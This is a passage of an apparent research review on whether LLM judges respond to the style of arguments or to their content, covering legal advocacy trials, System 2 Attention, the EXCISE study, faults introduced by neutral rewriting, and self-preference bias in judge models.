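On average, GPT-4o with the summary beat GPT-4o without it 61% of the time, and GPT-5.1 with the summary beat GPT-5.1 without it 54% of the time. The weaker advocate gained more, as expected if it had been missing good points. But the gain was small compared with the difference between advocates. With DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 90% of the time even when both had the summary.

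The rest of that difference may reflect content as well as rhetoric, since two lawyers can read the same file and still differ in which points they choose and how well they apply them to the facts. Suttle and Lillis also count logical structure as part of form, whereas a faithful neutral rewrite should preserve it. Their analysis of the submissions suggests that the advocates did choose different points. GPT-5.1 built its main argument on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, which usually relied on the law's purpose. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording won more often, but this may be because advocates turn to the law's purpose when their side has nothing better. The model that labelled the submissions also matched the human label for the main argument only half the time.

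The second test compares jurisdictions, because language models were probably trained on much more American law than Irish law. A judge trained on more of the relevant law should be better at recognising a good legal argument, so if content persuades, the quality of the advocate should matter more in American cases. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 judge set-ups, with and without the summary). For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 0.26 on the American cases, 0.21 on the English and Welsh cases and 0.08 on the Irish ones. With so few trials, a judge deciding by coin toss would score about 0.07, so the choice of advocate had little detectable effect on this judge in the Irish cases.

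The variation between jurisdictions was significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons, and each jurisdiction had only five cases. If the Irish cases happened to include more disputes where one side had a clear advantage, the advocates would matter less there, regardless of what the judge knew about Irish law.

### What a neutral rewrite would have to show

Both tests are indirect because Suttle and Lillis never held the content of an argument fixed and changed only its style. Giving an advocate better content may also improve its wording. An advocate with a good point can state it firmly and with less padding, and it could also borrow fluent legal prose from the summaries. The informed version could therefore have won partly on style. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some role in persuasion, but they cannot say how large that role is relative to the role of form.

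A direct test is to rewrite every argument in one plain style and repeat the trials. Suppose the stronger advocate wins 75% of the original trials and 65% after the rewriting, so that persuadability falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If the rewriter preserved the content, wording accounted for 0.10 and the remaining 0.15 most likely came from the content. Further neutralization could reduce that remainder only by damaging the arguments. A fall to zero would be suspicious, because the judge may have responded only to wording or the rewriter may have made every argument equally poor.

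The remaining influences can be good or bad. An advocate can mislead a judge by omitting an awkward precedent or choosing a false analogy, and a faithful rewrite would reproduce both. Researchers have directly tested uniform style on other kinds of text, but these 15 cases show why a large effect in one field may not carry over to another. The effect depends on how much the competing texts differ in content.

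### Sympathy and emotional statements

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, came closer to separating a legal reason from an emotional influence. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrait of the defendant with a lower-court decision that did or did not follow precedent, so the effects of sympathy and precedent could be measured separately. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o decide more like them.

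*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports the same pattern in later experiments. In one, AI models deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent outcomes. If this holds for other disputes, removing appeals to sympathy from legal arguments would gain little, because the AI judge already disregards them. But a sympathetic portrait consists of facts about the defendant, and the experiment did not vary how confidently or elegantly the parties wrote.

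Emotional pleas had mixed effects in a much larger simulation of juries. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Some of the others became milder and some harsher, but the average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

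These changes do not measure rhetoric alone, because a statement could express fear and also offer a legal justification, such as self-defence, which a neutral rewrite would have to keep. In one case, a juror acquitted a defendant after learning that she had acted to protect her family from retaliation, which is a new reason even if she gave it in an emotional speech. Some verdicts may also have changed by chance, particularly for models such as GPT-5.5, for which 8.8% of verdicts became milder and 9.0% harsher.

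Outside law, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examined which features of replies in online discussions were associated with being judged persuasive. Assertive wording had no significant association with persuasiveness for eight language models taken together (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no association) and a small one for people (1.07). Longer replies seemed more persuasive to both the models (1.36) and people (1.46). Length again combines content and form, since a longer reply may contain more reasons or more padding.

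### Disputes without a settled answer

Even a successful rewrite would not show whether the judge's verdicts had become more accurate. The 15 cases cannot directly measure how well the judge tells the right side from the wrong one, because competent judges had disagreed about which side was right.

The outcome of the real case is a poor substitute. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) summarised 500 split decisions of US appeal courts, the same collection that Suttle and Lillis used for their American cases. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4%. These models are old, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would expect even a good model to agree only slightly more than half the time, because the winning side's arguments were probably a little stronger and the decision moved the law in that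 side's favour. The summaries also had to present both sides with equal strength, which may have removed some of the evidence for the court's view.

The same models often contradicted themselves. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each question 20 times in identical words, using settings that should make a model most consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. In a case about commercial speech, the answer depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it did not. Both analyses were defensible, so it would be arbitrary to call either an error.

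Human opinion is no firmer a standard. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and to choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, or 55.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here chance alone would produce about 49.7%, so

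kappa = (0.556 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.12

or 0.116 before rounding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive.

The graduates' disagreement limits what any accuracy figure could mean. On the 80 pairs where they disagreed, a judge model can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two across all pairs cannot exceed 78%. If a remedy raised agreement with one graduate from 55% to 65%, it might have brought the judge closer to that person's taste and further from the other's. And because the graduates rated persuasiveness, even perfect agreement between them would not have established which argument had the better reasoning. To measure how well a model tells good legal reasoning from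 bad, a researcher would need easier questions with a clear answer, or arguments with a known error inserted.

### Changing the order of the parties

The order in which the parties appear can also change the verdict, independently of content and form. Suttle and Lillis repeated every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of outcomes changed, depending on the judge. Some judges favoured one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the first party in only 35% of trials. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first party in 51% of trials, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, the most of any judge.

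Part of this may be ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which is within that range, so order may have had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies disagreement in 3% to 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Order probably does affect this judge, unless seeing two opposing arguments makes it less consistent in general.

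Rewriting cannot correct this instability, because two plain arguments still have to appear in some order. The instability can also distort a test of rewriting, since some verdicts would change between two runs even if the new wording had no effect. Before attributing any change to a neutral style, researchers therefore need to present the original arguments more than once, in both orders, and count how many verdicts change.

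## How rewriting works and what it changes in a text

To measure how much wording affects a judge's scores, a researcher has to rewrite each argument in plain prose without changing its reasoning. A language model can do this quickly, but any mistakes it makes become part of the text the judge reads. If a weak argument scores well after rewriting, the judge may be giving scores that are too high, or the rewriter may have improved the argument.

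The procedure takes two calls to a language model. In the first, the model receives the issue Q and the argument R inside a prompt P, which contains the instructions for neutral rewriting, and returns a cleaned text R′. In the second, the judge receives its own instruction I, the issue and the cleaned text, and returns a score y:

R′ = LLM(P(Q, R))

y = LLM(I, Q, R′)

Rewriting and rating have to be separate calls, because a judge that does both in a single reply still has the ornate letter in its prompt. If the judge will compare two arguments, the rewriter should also rewrite each one in its own call. Otherwise it may carry a point from one letter into the other.

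Rhetoric can still affect the first call, because the rewriter reads the original. If a letter is written insistently, its rewritten version may state the premise more firmly than if the letter had been calm.

Rewriting also changes what style sensitivity measures. Suppose a perfect rewriter turns the ornate and plain letters about Mill Street into the same text. Any judge that scores identical texts identically will then have a style sensitivity of zero, however easily rhetoric would otherwise sway it. But a rewriter that reduced every letter to "The writer opposes the lane" would also produce a style sensitivity of zero, so a low figure means little until someone compares the rewrites with the originals.

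### System 2 Attention

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) describe an early version of the procedure in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*. "System 2" is a psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. Weston and Sukhbaatar argue that a language model's attention mechanism, which weights the parts of its input, tends to give some weight to irrelevant parts. In their example, several models gave Saratoga as the birthplace of Sam Liccardo, a mayor of San Jose, after reading two sentences about Saratoga, and gave Sunnyvale after reading about Sunnyvale.

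A model normally receives a context x and produces an answer, y ~ LLM(x). System 2 Attention first produces a cleaned context, x′ ~ LLM(P(x)), where P(x) is a prompt asking the model to rewrite x. It then answers from the cleaned context alone, y ~ LLM(x′). The symbol ~ means that the model samples its output, so rewriting the same text twice can give two different results.

The rewriting prompt instructs the model to extract the part of a user's text that is unbiased and not the user's opinion. It must put the context and the question under separate headings, because some models otherwise failed to copy all the context they needed. The second call adds the instruction "Answer in an unbiased way."

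Weston and Sukhbaatar used Llama 2 70B, now an old model, for both steps and tested the method on three tasks. The first task was answering factual questions that included a comment from the user. In the comment, the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one, always adding "but I'm really not sure". The table compares System 2 Attention with the unmodified prompt, two variants in which the original text stays visible, and an "oracle" prompt that never contained the comment.

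| What the model read | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.8 |
| Original prompt plus an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
| Original prompt and cleaned text together | 74.5 |
| Cleaned text only (System 2 Attention) | 80.3 |
| Prompt without the comment (oracle) | 82.0 |

System 2 Attention recovered most of the accuracy lost to the comments. Keeping the original text alongside the cleaned version lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Some of that gap could be chance, since the test used only 200 prompts, but it is consistent with the model continuing to use the opinion in the original text. Showing a judge both versions of an argument so that it can compare them is therefore likely to bring back some of the rhetoric's influence.

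Cleaning the text also had a disadvantage. When the user suggested the right answer, the unmodified prompt beat the oracle because the model tended to copy the suggestion. System 2 Attention lost this advantage by removing the suggestion. An unsure user's suggestion is still weak evidence, and the rewriter had no way to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

For the mathematics task, Weston and Sukhbaatar used GSM-IC, a set of 100 word problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. They changed the prompt to ask for related and useful text instead of unbiased text. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic, and by about 12 points when it was not. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

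The remaining task comes closest to judging arguments. The model commented on a quoted argument after the user said they liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 rated the comments for quality and for sentiment S, from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and Weston and Sukhbaatar defined objectivity as 5 − |S|. Quality stayed between 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. Objectivity was 2.23 with the original prompt, 3.0 with the oracle and 3.82 with System 2 Attention.

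A cleaned prompt scored higher than one that never contained the user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the quoted arguments also contained wording that swayed the model, and that the rewriter toned this down too. If so, it changed the texts the model was supposed to comment on. The higher score also doesn't mean that the comments became more accurate. A bad argument deserves a negative comment, but a commentator with nothing good or bad to say about any argument would score a perfect 5, just as the imaginary judge A had a perfect style sensitivity.

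System 2 Attention was designed to clean prompts for question answering, and its prompt would not work on arguments that a model has to judge. A rewriter that literally followed its instruction to remove opinions would delete the Mill Street letter's conclusion, that the council should not build the lane, because that conclusion is the writer's opinion.

### Later tests of cleaned prompts

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested System 2 Attention on newer models and found that its success depends heavily on the rewriter. The researchers took a set of multiple-choice medical questions and added to each one an irrelevant sentence meant to suggest a wrong option. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model switches from the correct answer, smudge cells, to teardrop cells.

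Each model cleaned the question and then answered it. Hong and colleagues counted a distracting sentence as kept if at least 80% of its content words remained after the rewriting. The table shows their results averaged over two kinds of distracting sentence.

| Model | Rewrites that kept the distraction, % | Accuracy with distraction, original text, % | Accuracy with distraction, rewritten text, % | Accuracy without distraction, original text, % |
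|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 10 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 40.7 | 55.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88 | 33.7 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99 | 19.9 | 21.0 | 42.4 |

When rewriting the text, Phi-4 usually removed the distraction and recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. Qwen3 8B usually copied the distraction into the rewritten text and recovered about a tenth. Where the distraction remained, rewriting raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Testing only Qwen3 8B would therefore make rewriting look ineffective, because that model mostly failed to remove the distraction.

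These are small models, and a stronger rewriter would probably do better. The distraction was also a whole sentence about somebody else, which a rewriter can delete without changing the rest. Rhetoric is harder to remove because it often shares a sentence with a premise. In the ornate Mill Street letter, the instruction to stand in the street and count bicycles sets the scene, but it is also the only statement of how few bicycles there are.

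Hong and colleagues also ran the rewriter on the same questions without any distraction. Accuracy changed by less than a point for Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so on balance the rewriting did little harm. A rewriter for arguments could be tested the same way, by giving it letters that are already plain and checking whether the judge's scores stay about the same, as they should.

Their own method, EXCISE, finds the sentence that most influences the answer and blocks the model's attention to it instead of rewriting the text. It blocks the sentence only if the model's internal states indicate that it doesn't fit the rest of the case. Without this condition, accuracy on questions with no distraction fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points, because the most influential sentence was often a key medical finding.

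Filtering is another way to clean a text. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) discusses System 2 Attention and sets out a comparison of original, summarised and filtered passages for question answering. The filter keeps only the sentences that most influenced the model's output. For an argument judge, this could keep sentences that should be removed and remove ones that should be kept, because the most influential sentence may be the best premise or the best piece of rhetoric, and its influence alone doesn't show which.

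### What models change when they rewrite arguments

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied how language models rewrite argumentative texts, but they asked the models to improve the texts rather than neutralize them. The texts were very short arguments in English and German and two sets of student essays, one of them in three successive drafts. Huber and Niklaus started with six models and discarded the two smallest, whose output was barely legible. The remaining four were two versions of Phi-3, OLMo 7B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

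The comparison of texts before and after rewriting covered 57 measures, including length, syllables per word, sentence structure, sentiment, coherence and persuasiveness. A classifier labelled each sentence as a main claim, a claim, a premise or none of these, with a reported accuracy of 77% for English and 65% for German.

The models shortened the essays by between 5% and 37% on average and lengthened the very short arguments by 40%. The rewrites generally used longer words. The English texts became slightly less positive in tone. For Llama 3.1, average sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, although some texts changed much more, in both directions.

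Rewriting raised persuasiveness, as rated by language models, for almost every combination of model and dataset, except for two small falls for OLMo. Two human reviewers, who did not know which version was which, also preferred the rewritten text 79% of the time in a sample of 20 texts per dataset. A neutral rewriter should not make arguments more persuasive, but these models were following their instructions, so the instructions need careful wording. A request for a "clearer" or "better" version may produce a more persuasive argument, and a judge would then be rating the rewriter's skill.

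Rewritten texts contained fewer premise sentences, but much of the apparent loss of premises may come from merged sentences. The texts lost an average of 4.9, 6.6 and 8.9 premise sentences in the three drafts, 2.5 in the other student essays and 0.1 in the very short arguments. The classifier counts sentences, so joining two premises with "and" lowers the count just as deleting one does. The models often merged sentences. Llama 3.1 made 5.5 to 7.8 merges per text in the three drafts and deleted fewer than one sentence outright.

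A closer reading of ten texts per dataset showed problems that the counts would not show. When an essay contained references, Llama 3.1 sometimes invented more. It also left weak reasoning unchanged. One essay claimed, without explaining how, that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs, and Llama 3.1 neither explained the claim nor removed it.

Leaving weak points in place is useful for neutralization, because a judge can only penalise those that remain in the text. Inventing references is a serious fault, because it credits the author with evidence that does not exist, and experiments by Yin and colleagues showed that such evidence can persuade judges.

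Huber and Niklaus conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change. Their measures are too indirect to establish this, because a rewrite can match its original in tone and coherence while making different claims. They also say they did not assess logical soundness.

Another way to control style is to write a new text from the original's content. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, did this with 8,485 machine-learning papers. GPT-4o-mini extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper, leaving out narrative and references. A language model then wrote 30 abstracts from each extract, each in a different persona, from cautious to visionary. GPT-4o compared abstracts of the same paper in pairs and chose the one that made stronger claims. The most cautious persona won 14% of its comparisons with the papers' real abstracts,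 and the boldest won 94%.

Qiu and colleagues wanted to separate style from content because bold wording can reflect either strong results or a tendency to exaggerate. But their definition of style includes some content. They count a style as stronger if it broadens the range of cases a finding applies to, and as weaker if it states prerequisites and limitations. "The method works" and "the method works on small datasets" are different claims, and a judge needs to know which one the author made. A neutral rewriter that made every text moderately bold would weaken some claims and strengthen others.

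### Four errors in rewriting the Mill Street letter

Neither study measured how often a neutral rewrite changes the reasoning, but examples of such errors are easy to construct. The table shows four, and in each the rewrite is plain, fluent and close to the original.

| Error | Original | Faulty rewrite | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a hedge | I suspect that hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, so the council should not build a cycle lane there. | Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street. Therefore the council should not build a cycle lane there. | Too kind |
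| Supplies a missing premise | Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, so the council should not build a cycle lane there. | Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, and a lane would not attract more cyclists. Therefore the council should not build one there. | Too kind |
| Repairs a fallacy | If nobody wanted a lane, hardly anyone would cycle on Mill Street. Hardly anyone does. So nobody wants a lane. | Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street. This is some evidence that few people want a lane. | Too kind |
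| Deletes testimony | I have cycled along Mill Street every day for six years and rarely meet another cyclist. The council should not build a lane there. | Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street. Therefore the council should not build a lane there. | Too harsh |

Dropping a hedge usually helps the author, because it hides that a firm conclusion rests on a suspicion. But it hurts the author when the conclusion depends on the doubt. For example, a writer might suspect that hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street and sensibly conclude that the council should count the bicycles before deciding. If the rewriter states the suspicion as a fact, the count looks pointless, and the judge will be too harsh.

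The premise added in rewriting answers the main objection to the letter, that people might cycle on Mill Street if it had a lane. The author never considered that objection and shouldn't get credit for answering it. But a judge that rates the new premise as false may mark the letter down for a claim the author never made. The score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how plausible the judge rates the premise.

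The third letter commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". People might avoid cycling on Mill Street because it is dangerous, and want a lane for the same reason. The rewrite replaces the fallacy with a modest and reasonable inference, so the verdict will be too favorable. A rewriter might make this change unintentionally, because the reasonable version is the more familiar way to put the point.

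Testimony is easy to mistake for decoration because it is personal and often comes as a story, so a prompt that asks for the removal of opinion or anecdote will remove it too. Without the testimony about six years of cycling, the premise in the fourth letter has no support, and a judge will probably rate the argument too low. If the testimony were poor, say from a cousin who once drove through the town, deleting it would hide a weakness and might lead the judge to rate the argument too high.

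Rewriting errors matter most in a comparison when they favour one side. Repairs tend to raise weak arguments more than strong ones, because weak arguments have more to repair. If a rewriter repairs the bicycle letter and leaves the fire-engine letter as it was, the gap between them shrinks, and the judge may get worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones even though style sways it less. Deleting testimony puts letters that rely on personal experience at a disadvantage. This can hurt residents, who may have little other evidence, more than organisations, which can commission surveys.

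### Checking a rewrite against its original

The most direct check is for people to read both texts and mark whatever the rewriter added, removed or changed. Asking them an easier question is not a substitute. In the study by Huber and Niklaus, reviewers chose the version they preferred, and repairing a fallacy would make them more likely to choose the rewrite. Qiu and colleagues asked 42 people which of two abstracts made stronger claims, which tested how well their judge model measured boldness, not whether the abstracts matched the papers.

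Even readers who are asked the right question will miss some changes. Someone who has just read the original may fill in an unstated premise without noticing, and then see nothing new when the rewriter states it. One way to avoid this is to have one person list the premises and conclusion of the original, have another list those of the rewrite, and compare the lists. That takes more work, and the two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to the rewriter.

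A second check is whether the original and the rewrite entail each other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. A language model can test both directions. The rewriter has added or strengthened something if the original does not entail the rewrite, and has removed or weakened something if the rewrite does not entail the original.

Checking whether the original entails the rewrite detects the dropped hedge, because "I suspect that hardly anyone cycles" does not entail that hardly anyone does. It also detects the added premise about attracting cyclists. Checking whether the rewrite entails the original detects the deleted testimony and the repaired fallacy, since "few people want a lane" does not entail that nobody does. But this second check also flags harmless deletions. The neutral version of the ornate letter does not entail that the lane would be a monument in green paint,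 so somebody has to decide which losses matter.

A more serious problem with entailment is that it only tests which claims a text makes, while an argument also depends on which claims support which. "Hardly anyone cycles there, so the council should not build a lane" and "the council should not build a lane, so hardly anyone cycles there" assert the same two things and therefore entail each other, but the second argument is absurd. A rewrite that swapped the premise and conclusion would pass an entailment check in both directions.

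The check would also miss some added premises. The original letter states that hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street and that the council should not build the lane. In standard logic, those two claims entail "if hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, the council should not build the lane". The rewriter could therefore add this premise undetected and make the argument valid. To catch this, the check has to compare the premises separately from the conclusion.

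Long texts are harder to check by entailment. Candussio describes an earlier method for verifying answers this way, in which a model first rewrites the relevant sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name. Its designers found that whole passages contain too much irrelevant material and require too many other kinds of reasoning. Testing a letter sentence by sentence would need the same rewriting, which can also go wrong.

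The third check is a control in which the same model, told to keep the style, paraphrases each argument. The judge then scores the original, the paraphrase and the neutral version. If scores change as much after the paraphrase as after neutralization, the plain style probably isn't the cause. The judge may give higher scores to prose written by a language model, or the rewriter may make mistakes regardless of its instructions.

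Comparing the neutralized text with a paraphrase meant to keep the original rhetoric shows whether neutral style itself affects the scores, but not whether either rewrite is faithful. If the model drops "I suspect" from both versions, the error affects both scores and can't be detected by comparing them. The paraphrase may also lose some of the rhetoric, and the comparison will then understate the effect of neutralization.

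### The cost in extra calls

When a judge scores a single argument, rewriting it first raises the number of model calls from one to two. Comparing two arguments takes three calls instead of one, or four instead of two if the judge sees both orders. The relative increase is smaller when the judge compares the same arguments repeatedly, because each argument needs only one rewrite. Ten arguments make 45 pairs, which take 90 calls to compare in both orders, so ten rewrites add about 11% more calls.

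Counting calls underestimates the work of rewriting, because a rewriter has to produce a whole text, while a judge may return only a number. In tests by Hong and colleagues, three small models took about 0.04 seconds to pick an answer directly, 3.2 to 4.2 seconds with System 2 Attention, and 2.0 to 6.1 seconds with chain-of-thought prompting. Rewriting is much slower than answering directly but takes about as long as chain-of-thought prompting, at least for texts as short as exam questions.

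Rewriting takes more computation as the text gets longer. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that a model could instead generate only a list of the parts to leave out. This would also prevent the model from adding a premise or inventing a reference when it rewrites an argument. However, it could still delete a hedge or testimony, and it could not turn a rhetorical question into a claim.

A careful experiment takes far more model calls than routine use. If a researcher compares each pair of arguments in three versions (original, paraphrased and neutral), in both orders, and runs every comparison twice to measure ordinary inconsistency, each pair needs 12 judge calls. Writing the new versions takes four more calls, and checking the two neutral rewrites for entailment in both directions takes another four, which brings the total to 20 per pair.

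## Two tests of giving every answer the same style

A direct test of style neutralization would measure a judge's style sensitivity and discrimination on everyday arguments before and after a rewriter puts them all into one plain style. As of October 2026, there appears to be no such published experiment.

Several studies contain part of such a test. Yin and colleagues and Soumik tested judges on pairs with a known correct verdict, but none of their remedies rewrites the text. Suttle and Lillis used real disputes but left the advocates' arguments as they were. *Style over Substance?* (2026) did rewrite argumentative texts. It changed how fluent and how confident scientific papers sounded, then had models review them. With the default instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the version in native-sounding English for 17% of 126 papers, the non-native version for 21%, and neither for 62%.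 The difference between 17% and 21% is well within chance. Under a reviewer prompt that the paper labels biased, the model preferred the native version for 44% and the non-native one for 10%. Instructions can therefore make a judge sensitive to a kind of style that it otherwise mostly ignores. But nobody knows what score each paper deserved, so the experiment has no measure of accuracy, and its rewriting added differences in style instead of removing them.

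Two experiments come closer to testing style neutralization because they make the style of the judged texts more uniform and can check the verdicts against an answer key or an expert's mark. One uses short answers to reading-comprehension questions, and the other uses students' solutions to math problems.

### A judge's preference for its own wrong answers

Judge models tend to favour their own text, a bias known as self-preference. If a judge recognises its own text by the wording, giving every answer the same style should reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with five judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

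The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words each, with multiple-choice questions that people have answered. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason, so each answer was a very small argument with the option as its conclusion and the reason as its premise. A judge then received the passage, the question and two answers, one of them its own, and had to name the correct one without explaining its choice.

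Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the verdict if it changed with the order. Self-preference is harmless when the judge's own answer is right, so they concentrated on the "harmful cases", in which the judge's own answer is wrong and every vote for it is an error.

The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell further in the harmful cases. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer better than the other model's in 73% of pairs, but it was better in 66% according to the answer key. In a separate task, the judges had to identify which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, recognising an answer was correlated with preferring it (0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

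A correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. A model asked the same question twice will often pick the same option, so it can identify its own answer by looking for the option it agrees with. Agreement would then explain both the recognition and the preference, whatever the style.

### Replacing two words

To separate style from agreement, Mahbub and Feng had Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The replaced words could not be very common or appear in the question. In the harmful cases, all five judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answer. Four additional judges showed the same pattern.

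| Judge | Correct in harmful cases, original, % | Correct in harmful cases, two words replaced, % | Own answer recognised, original, % | Own answer recognised, two words replaced, % | Change in overall accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 | −0.26 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | +2.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | +0.05 |

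The improvements are modest, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time after the replacement. The table also only partly supports the idea that the judges improved because they no longer recognised their own text. Mistral Small almost never recognised its own answers even before the replacement, yet its accuracy in the harmful cases rose the most.

Random variation could account for some of the gain. A judge that is right 27% of the time would move towards 50% if its verdicts became more erratic. This would not explain the improvement in GLM-4.5-Air, which began above 50%. Discarding inconsistent verdicts may also have raised the measured accuracy. If the new wording makes a consistently wrong verdict depend on the order of the answers, that verdict is no longer counted, so accuracy rises even though the judge gets no more verdicts right.

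The last column includes the pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 1.06% for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng regard the replacement as a stable method that preserves justified self-preference, but it evidently did not preserve enough of it for DeepSeek-V3.

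A good judge can easily lose accuracy this way because its own answers are usually right. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 is right in 66 of 100 pairs and wrong in 34, and that the new wording makes it abandon its own answer in 5% of each group. It would lose 3.3 correct verdicts and gain 1.7, but a test limited to the harmful cases would record only the gain.

### Checking for damaged answers

Self-preference might also have dropped because replacing words made the judge's answer worse, not because the judge no longer recognized it. Mahbub and Feng checked this in three ways. First, they gave the same pairs, with the same replaced words, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges changed their preferences much less than judges assessing their own work. If the synonyms had only made the answers worse, both groups should have changed their preferences about equally.

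They also had OpenAI's o3 compare the original and altered answers, as a stand-in for human opinion, and it found little difference in quality. Finally, they hired 30 people to compare the two versions of 500 answers without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, and the 2,500 judgements showed no significant preference. With that many judgements, even a split of roughly 52% to 48% would probably have come close to significance, so any noticeable loss of quality must have been small.

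In a further experiment, Mahbub and Feng used programs, which let them test more strictly whether a change of style had preserved the content. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B judged their own programs against those of six other models, in cases where their own program was wrong and the other one worked. Another model rewrote code in a different style, and Mahbub and Feng ran it to check that it still produced the same output, discarding the 2% that did not. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and rival and stayed the same in the other four. Some of the groups were tiny. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against Llama 3.2 1B rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, which is what a change from four to five correct verdicts out of six would produce.

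An argument, unlike a program, cannot be run to check that a rewrite preserved its meaning. The programming result therefore shows what a change of style can do when the content is known to be unchanged, but confirming that for rewritten letters would take longer.

### Putting the rival answer in the judge's style

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer without changing its meaning, so that both answers sounded like the judge. The judges became better at telling which answer was originally theirs, and in the harmful cases they chose their own wrong answer more often than before. Mahbub and Feng had expected that removing the difference in style altogether would help more than replacing two words.

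In Mahbub and Feng's explanation, a judge can recognise and prefer an answer because it sounds familiar or because of what they call shared belief, meaning that the answer agrees with the judge's own. Once both answers sound alike, shared belief has the greater influence. The judge picked option A when it answered the question, and it still treats option A as correct when it compares the two answers.

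Shared belief explains well why the bias survived the paraphrasing, but it is less clear why the bias grew. If familiar wording had made the judge favor its own answer, giving the rival the same wording should have removed that advantage and left only the existing effect of belief. For the bias to grow, either belief would have to matter more when the answers don't differ in style, or the judge would have to have preferred the rival's original style to its own. Mahbub and Feng's results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

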